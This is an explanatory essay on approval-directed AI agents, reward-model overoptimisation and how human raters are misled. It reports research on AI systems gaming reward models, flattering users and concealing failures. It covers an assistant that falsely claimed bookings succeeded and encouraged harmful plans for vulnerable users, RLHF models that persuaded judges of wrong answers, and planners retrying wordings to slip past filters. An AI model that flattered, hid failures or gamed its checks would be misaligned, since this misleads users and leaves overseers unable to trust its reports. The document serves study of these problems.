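Some actions have to be taken without predicting Hugh's approval. A computer can't predict whether Hugh would approve before every move of a number in memory, because making the prediction requires moving numbers too. At that level the machine follows instructions, and the hope is that people chose them well. Christiano points out that the same is true of goal-directed systems.

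A more serious objection is that Hugh can misjudge a step in a calculation as easily as an action, so the method may only move the errors from actions to steps. The defence is that small steps are easier to judge, and that the overseer should be smarter than whatever process generates them. This is plausible for steps that someone can describe in words, but the steps inside a neural network are mostly enormous numbers of multiplications with no such description. Standard training also adjusts them by working backwards from the output, so it optimises what the system does and not how it does it. Christiano raised this problem himself and left open whether user feedback could shape internal processes directly.

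He also doubted that much could go wrong while choosing one action, even if every internal decision aimed at a high V(a) for the final action. The agent would be goal-directed only until it had chosen, and a harmful choice would score badly. This argument depends on V being right, so it doesn't help against an action that the overseer wrongly approves of.

### Choosing and defining the overseer

Christiano's definition depends on what the overseer would say after considering an action at length, and long consideration can change people. He worried that after thinking for a very long time he might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He therefore prefers a modest version, such as what someone would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. This is easier to predict and leaves less time for strange ideas, but it gives up some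 of the benefit of thinking for longer, including time to see through a clever proposal.

The description of whose approval counts could also be wrong. If the agent predicted the approval of someone other than Hugh, that person would have a reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise notice the error and fix it. The agent would then deceive Hugh on that person's behalf. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious problem, because a faulty description of Hugh is unlikely to happen to describe another intelligent person. It more likely describes nothing coherent, which would make the agent useless.

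His exceptions mostly involve agents that learn from examples. Suppose a drug company's sales representative gets access to the form where the hospital manager enters ratings. If the agent predicts the form's ratings well, it may start acting on the representative's wishes before the representative has entered anything. In the worst case, those actions give the representative access to the form. The hospital could guard against this with passwords and signed records, and by checking the ratings against what the manager remembers giving.

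### Strengthening the overseer

If the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits the system, one solution is to strengthen the overseer as the agent improves. *Amplification* does this by having similar agents help a person judge each new agent.

In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes a version that he thought engineers could have started coding at the time. One learning system, A, proposes each action, and 99% of the time the action goes ahead. In the other 1% of cases, a second system, B, can challenge it. If B does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, and she can use as many other approval-directed agents as she wants to help her find faults. If the ward's agent takes 10,000 actions a year, about 100 go to B, and the manager sees only those that B challenges. A learns to propose actions that would score well if she reviewed them.

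For this to work, an agent must be nearly as good at explaining an action as at choosing it. The manager, with help, must be able to evaluate the explanations as well as if she were as smart as her helpers. Agents must also not find actions that defeat the evaluation, such as threatening her or breaking into her computer. Christiano acknowledged that this is hard. For instance, an AI that has learned to fly a drone usually can't explain why a particular adjustment was right.

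He had already dropped one safeguard from earlier versions, a slightly less intelligent filter, or "watchdog", that each system's output passed through before the person saw it. A and B might learn to communicate with the filter, in which case its lower intelligence would guarantee nothing. He said this might be a bad sign of surprises to come.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses amplification. In the approval-based form, engineers train a model to maximise the approval of a person who has the model's help, so the help improves as the model does. In another form, they train the model to imitate the answers the assisted person would give.

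With perfect training, imitation would amount to a vast tree of people consulting one another, and its safety would depend on those people. The corresponding tree for approval has models between the people, each optimized for the approval of the person it advises. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because any of the models might game the ratings. Training for approval also directly rewards a model for fooling people, so it could become more deceptive, hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect. He mentions a variant that avoids this, in which the person scores an answer by how closely it matches the answer she would have given before seeing it.

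Approval has advantages in his account too. Judging an idea is generally easier than coming up with it, so a model trained on approval could produce useful ideas that no person would have had. It could also produce ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. People will notice if these fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, as a new way of staffing the hospital might, the approach will look better than it is.

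Hubinger's assessment is theoretical, and no experiments show how often the gaming would happen, but it identifies a weakness in the plan to strengthen the overseer with approval-directed helpers. The manager relies on these helpers to tell her when she is being misled, and each has learned to say things she approves of. Christiano's B has a reason to expose A, which helps, but the manager also decides whether B's challenge was appropriate.

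### Christiano's open questions in 2026

Christiano ended the 2014 essay with three main concerns. The first two were whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether people could define approval for a machine by examples. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he considered more important, was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goals inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

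Progress since then has helped most with defining approval. As an easy case, he had imagined a system that could estimate, when asked in plain English, how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours' thought. Anyone can now ask a language model that question, and these models predict average American views of everyday manners well. It is much less clear whether they can predict what one particular person would conclude after hours of thought, because almost all the ratings researchers collect are quick.

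*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses the other difficulties. It rejects IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), Christiano's programme for building such agents, as unable to produce very powerful AI. It keeps the idea of an agent whose current overseer evaluates its plans, and describes two unsolved problems. First, no person could evaluate enough plans, since even one human considers several a second. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which will sometimes differ from the real person. Second, the stand-in has only the overseer's knowledge. If the agent is inventing a new technology and has to consider an exotic physical effect that the overseer has never heard of, the stand-in's prediction of her opinion is worthless.

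The essay's evidence that the idea can work comes from human pride. Someone who greatly admires an honest friend would love to have that friend's approval, but he usually won't try to win it by tricking the friend into thinking he is honest, because he imagines the friend disapproving of the trick while he is still considering it. Human brains evidently can work this way, at least sometimes, so choosing actions by predicted approval is compatible with general intelligence.

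That doesn't mean engineers can reproduce it in a machine, and the essay offers no plan for doing so. A commenter also pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. A real friend can at least object, but only to what he finds out about.

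## What happens when a system is optimised against an approval model

An agent that always takes the option with the highest predicted approval will sometimes choose one because the model has overestimated its approval. This can happen even if the overseer is careful, honest and impossible to flatter. How often it happens and how much harm it does depend on the kinds of errors the approval model makes and how hard the larger system searches for high scores.

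### Choosing high scores also chooses errors

Suppose the hospital's planner writes 100 plans and the approval model scores each one. Every score is the sum of two parts,

U = V + X

where V is how much people would really approve of the plan and X is the model's error. Suppose too that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

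The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of that is real. The share of the score that reflects true approval is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the share is one half, so the winner has an expected true approval of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77. The errors average zero over all 100 plans, but the managers don't get an average plan. They get the one with the highest score, and a large positive error is one of the ways a plan can get there.

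If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winner would score about 5.6, but its true value would be about 1.1, a fifth of its score.

Searching still helps in this example. A plan picked at random has an expected true approval of 0, the highest-scoring of 100 plans has 1.77, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has 2.72. The managers will be disappointed if they expect true approval to be as high as the score, but letting the planner write more plans never lowers the expected true approval.

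### When a few errors are very large

That reassuring result depends on the errors being well behaved. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 contains a phrase that gets the model's top score regardless of the rest of the plan, and that these plans are as good as the others on average.

| Plans the planner writes | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Winner's expected true approval | The same without the phrase problem |
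|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

Searching through more plans helps up to about a hundred plans and does harm after that. With 10,000 plans, the managers would do about as well picking one at random. A test on a few hundred ordinary plans would probably miss the problem.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

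*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a general version, in which a system accepts any option whose approval score is above a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. When the score's error is independent of true approval, the outcome depends on how likely very large values of each are. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, as is common for financial returns. If the error is heavy-tailed and true approval has a sufficiently lighter tail, the accepted options end up no better than average, because extremely high scores usually come from enormous errors. If the error's tail is light enough and true approval has no upper limit, the accepted options get better without limit.

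The independence assumption matters a lot. In a counterexample from the same paper, the model scores excellent and terrible options exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none has a heavy tail. But a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling option that the model overrates as from an option that is actually that good, so a search for the highest scores returns mediocre options.

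Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for strings that would get unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers warn that they couldn't search every possible text and that the errors of real reward models probably depend on quality. They favour this dependence as the explanation for why performance falls in practice even when the tails look light.

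### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this decline. Finding out what people think of answers chosen under heavy optimisation takes a great many human ratings, which are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

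They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. At each level of optimisation, they scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

To measure the amount of optimisation they used the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the optimised system gives to its answers with those that the original system gave:

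KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is the new one. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is roughly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the model's faults reduce it later. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

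Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β shrank smoothly, so quality rose for longer and peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A larger language model started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller one's.

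The independent error in the hospital example can't produce such a peak, because true approval still rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike anything the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers well past the point where people want them.

Because the gold model stands in for human raters, the experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one and treats the large one's mistakes about people as the truth. It therefore leaves out cases where raters are misled. Gao and colleagues also expected their formulas to fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

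### What newer models show

The same rise and fall appears with newer models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write n answers to each test question and used a reward model to pick the best one. The questions had known answers, so they could count how many picks were right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at the same n.

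Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that adjust a language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. The study used another language model's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth.

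Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much safe optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They give an upper bound on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Even a perfect learner can only find the best relevant answer among them, and the best of m normal draws grows only as √(2 ln m).

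If p is 1%, then 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 support at most 4.2, so 500 times the data less than doubles the maximum gain. The formula also suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. The best gain at each data size closely followed √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the comparisons contained no noise. The results clearly rule out gains proportional to the data or to its square root, but they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which fitted almost as well and, with the smallest reward model and noisy comparisons, slightly better. Aouad and colleagues chose among existing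 answers or reweighted them, and they leave tests with human raters and full training to later work.

### Why a small training error is not enough

Testing the approval model until its average error is tiny may not prevent this. Suppose the hospital's training data contain 100,000 plans, of which 10 replace interpreters with patients' children. The model scores all the others correctly, but it gives these 10 a score of 2 when people would give them −3. Its average error is 5 × 10/100,000, or 0.0005. If the best honest plan scores 1.9, the planner picks one of these 10, and the hospital gets 4.9 points less approval than the honest plan would have earned.

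The average error does limit the loss if every plan the planner could choose makes up at least a share s of the training data. The loss from taking the top-scoring plan then can't exceed the average error divided by s. In the hospital example, that limit is 0.0005/0.0001, or 5, and the actual loss is close to it. The guarantee applies when the planner chooses from a fixed list and the training data cover all of it. A planner that writes free text can produce plans that appear nowhere in the data, so s is zero and the average error no longer limits the loss. To be safe against every possible choice, a model has to be accurate about plans that almost nobody proposes.

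Even an approval model that fits people's comparisons perfectly can go wrong when engineers misread what those comparisons mean. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a decision problem with three states, which is roughly like running a hospital ward. Each day a recovering patient has a 10% chance of being well enough to go home. The ward loses 1 point when a patient is cleared to leave but still in bed, and gains 13 when a patient goes home. A ward that sends patients home promptly averages 1 point a day.

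People comparing these states would judge each one by what it leads to. On that basis, a recovering patient might score 0, a cleared patient 10 and a patient going home 12. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would learn exactly these scores. But a system that maximises their total would keep a cleared patient in bed forever, because that scores 10 every day while sending patients home averages less than 2, even though the ward would lose a point a day. The proof assumes that the comparisons link all the states and that the system optimises the total fully. A system that maximised only the next score would send the patient home, which is one reason to reward each step separately.

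### Using several models

A common remedy is to train several approval models and combine their scores, by averaging or by taking a more cautious figure when they disagree. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital chooses the plan with the highest average score out of 100.

| Models | Correlation between their errors | Winner's expected true approval |
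|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.77 |
| Five | 0 | 2.29 |
| Five | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Any number | 0.5 | At most 2.05 |
| A perfect model | – | 2.51 |

The rows with 0.5 are probably the realistic ones, since models from competing companies tended to make the same mistakes in the tests of everyday manners. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including those in a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors, which concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. When one phrase leads all the models to the same wrong score, a rule that checks for disagreement will not detect the error.

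### Scoring unfamiliar options lower

A related idea, *pessimism*, is to use a low estimate of an option's value when the model has little evidence about it. Aouad and colleagues report an earlier theoretical result that, if the data cover the right cases, a system trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward fails.

Yu and colleagues built a practical version for best-of-n. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only typical answers. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so it roughly measures how unusual an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score. They trained the penalty on GSM8K alone and tested it on GSM8K and two other datasets. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed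 by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the fall on familiar problems but much less of it on unfamiliar ones. Surprisingly, the last column shows that on both unfamiliar sets the system did best when it ignored the reward model and took the most typical answer. Optimising against a reward model that far outside its training was worse than not using it at all.

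At the hospital, pessimism would have lowered the score of the plan to use patients' children because the plan was unusual, but it would also have lowered the score of a good plan that nobody had tried before. That is acceptable if the planner's ordinary suggestions are fine, but a serious drawback if the hospital wanted the planner for its originality.

### Staying close to a trusted system

Engineers also often limit how far training can move a system from its starting point, usually with a reward penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty didn't improve the best quality the system could reach at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping training early, although they note that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early helps if someone knows when to stop, but the reward model's score doesn't show when quality peaks,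 so people have to keep rating new answers to find out.

Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a system's KL divergence from the original can fail completely if the approval model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The approval model then overrates about one in a billion of the original system's answers by more than 1,000. If training raises that to one in a thousand, the average score goes up by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same rise would need a divergence of at least 0.5. Because the system has hardly changed, the penalty on divergence is small, and 999 answers in 1,000 are no better than before.

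They don't claim that training would necessarily find such a solution, and the real reward model they attacked didn't allow one. Using the highest-scoring text from their search in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by 0.026 at a divergence of more than 13.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a limit on divergence is too conservative. It restricts all unusual answers equally, including good ones, so extra searching brings little benefit.

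### Retraining on new samples

If optimisation leads a system to produce outputs that the approval model scores unreliably, people can rate those outputs and retrain the model on the ratings. For example, the managers might rate the planner's 50 highest-scoring plans every month. They would soon notice the magic phrase and mark down the plans that contain it.

Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth in reinforcement learning. If engineers divide the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the final gold score rises by

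β d ln k

The second round adds 0.69βd, while the tenth adds only 0.11βd. The estimate relies on the untested assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. With α unchanged, retraining wouldn't recover the part of each score lost to ordinary random error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

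*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward by comparing the behaviour of a system that optimises it with the behaviour of a reference system. If the true reward is a linear function of the features the method uses, the total shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds the average shortfall per round would be about a tenth as large. This result may not apply to human approval, because nobody knows whether approval is linear in any convenient set of features.

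All of this takes continuing human work, and people correct the system's mistakes only after it has made them. That delay is acceptable when the system is writing plans for a meeting, but much less so when it is carrying them out.

### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, a method that makes no assumption about what the errors look like. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would ordinarily take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

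Suppose the trusted distribution contains a disastrous action with probability p. Even if the model mistakenly ranks that action first, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most p/q, because it only discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains by 1/q. If p is one in a million and q is 0.01, the chance is at most one in ten thousand. The same reasoning applies to expected harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, the expected harm from relying on a quantiliser with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that from relying on the trusted distribution itself, and no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

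Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee if all the candidates come from a trusted source. The chance of picking a disastrous action can't exceed the chance that one is among the n candidates, which is at most n × p. In the example with the magic phrase, the best of 100 plans had the phrase 10% of the time, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would pick a plan with the phrase equally often. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a softer form of best-of-n that picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones. This lets engineers adjust the optimisation pressure more finely.

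The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ordinary actions include rare but catastrophic ones, a quantiliser can make those catastrophic actions up to 1/q times as likely, and MIRI notes that the method does badly when ordinary actions tend to have extreme results. The method also does badly over repeated choices. A hospital that used a quantiliser for 10,000 choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% if it had followed the trusted distribution throughout.

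*When to use quantilization* argues that quantilisation beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are clearly better than the typical one. If the great plans are all very rare, a quantiliser cautious enough to be safe will seldom pick them, so imitating people does about as well.

### The same model as a target and as a filter

The p/q rule can also be used to compare uses of an approval model. The hospital's filter, which sends suspicious actions to a manager, lets 9,415 of 10,000 actions go ahead without review, so it can raise the share of any kind of bad action among these actions by a factor of at most 10,000/9,415, or 1.06. The next table uses the earlier assumption that true approval and error are independent and equally variable.

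| Use of the score | Largest factor by which a rare bad plan can become more likely | Average error in the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes 94% of plans | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10 | 1.24 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 1.77 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 100 | 1.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on the score | No fixed limit | Keeps growing with training |

A filter this lenient puts very little optimisation pressure on the model, so errors that would ruin it as a training signal may hardly matter. The filter still misses bad actions that the model overrates, but it doesn't search for them. By contrast, a strict filter that passes only the top 1% of plans is a quantiliser with q = 0.01, and the threshold results of Kwa and colleagues apply to it directly. If the errors have heavy tails, raising the threshold eventually lowers the quality of the plans that pass, because most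 of them pass by mistake.

The comparison also assumes that the planner ignores the filter when it writes its plans. Suppose the filter would wrongly pass 1 in 100 wordings of a bad plan. A planner that submits one wording gets the plan through 1% of the time. If it can try a new wording after each refusal, it succeeds within 200 attempts 87% of the time. Claude Code's rule that a person takes over after three blocks in a row would keep the figure near 3%, as long as the agent's later attempts were no more likely to pass than its first.

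If engineers trained the planner on which plans passed the filter, the filter would in effect become a reward model, and the logs would show more and more plans passing at the first attempt. The logs would show the same thing if the plans had improved, so the managers would have to read some of the plans that passed to find out whether they were better or the planner had only learned to pass the filter.

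## How the people who give approval can be misled

Suppose the hospital's planner describes the early-discharge plan in two ways. One version includes the estimate that about 30 more patients a year will return to the emergency room. The other leaves this out and praises the managers' boldness. The approval model predicts that 50% of managers would accept the candid version and 90% the flattering one, and a trial with real managers gives exactly those figures. More training data or a second model would not help, because the approval model already predicts the managers' responses correctly and the mistake is in the managers' judgment of the plan.

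An AI system can win approval it doesn't deserve in four main ways:

- It can flatter people, by praising them or agreeing with what they already believe.
- It can hide things they have no way to see, such as a failed attempt to book a follow-up appointment.
- It can produce work that is wrong but persuasive, so that even a careful reader misses the error.
- It can change what they want, for example with a year of messages that make returning patients seem unimportant.

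A manager who has come to care less about returning patients may sincerely approve of the plan even when she has all the facts. Her approval isn't a mistake by her present standards, so nobody can point one out to her. Christiano's idea of consulting the overseer as she was before the action addresses this case. Most of the experiments concern flattery, concealment and persuasive errors instead.

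### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that are long out of date. The assistants' comments on a poem or an argument became more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user answered a correct statement with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

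To find out whether human raters encourage AI systems to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

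Researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer agreeing with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no reasons, while the agreeing answers were each the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

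Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but the reduction was larger when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the model's input. Reinforcement learning against the original reward model increased other kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so rater bias cannot be the whole cause.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy by testing 13 versions of models from five families, from raw to released. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models and present in every version that had gone through later training. That training includes both imitating example answers and optimising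 for people's preferences, so the result doesn't single out approval as the cause. They also found that when the user's objection names an alternative, most of the later versions give up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. If a manager objects that the return rate is surely 2%, the planner's high confidence in 6% may therefore offer little protection.

Fixing one kind of flattery may also leave others in place. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the answers told the kinds apart just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal representations of them were perfectly separable.

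All these measurements depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. A model that changes its answer after an objection is being sensible if the user knows more about the subject. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and notes that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. The measurements therefore show how often a model yields to its user, but are only indirect evidence of how often users give approval they would later regret.

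### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

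The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

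OpenAI's review before release shows how hard this kind of failure is to detect. The update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions. An accurate approval model would have supported the same decision by predicting that users would like the update.

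OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. These changes would let a few people's considered judgement sometimes override the measured approval of many users.

### Hidden failures and vulnerable users

Users can rate only what they notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

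In one task, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

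The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model was worse at recognising. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

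Another task used therapy-like conversations in which users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing. Only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded honest advice. The assistant could earn the most reward by telling the two groups apart, and it learned to do this in training. It encouraged the harmful plans of the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

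Ordinary checks are likely to miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. With the same share of vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Its written reasoning was not much help either, because the model almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

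In a third task, which comes closest to changing the rater, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the assistant for results over as many as ten steps, which should favour slow manipulation most, but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attribute to unstable training. There is therefore still little experimental evidence on gradual changes to what people want.

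The simulated users' weaknesses were built into the experiment, so it can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. But it shows that a system trained on approval can learn harmful behaviour towards exploitable users even when they are a small minority. OpenAI's experience suggests that real ratings contain some of the same weaknesses.

### Persuasive but wrong work

Raters who try hard to be accurate can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.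 The researchers knew which outputs were correct and paid the judges more for being right.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Judges' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
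| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, down from 58.3% before training, but it passed every test the judge wrote.

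In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the code behind these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. According to a language model they used as a checker, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage. The system therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not reward it for being right, so the only way left to score higher was to argue well.

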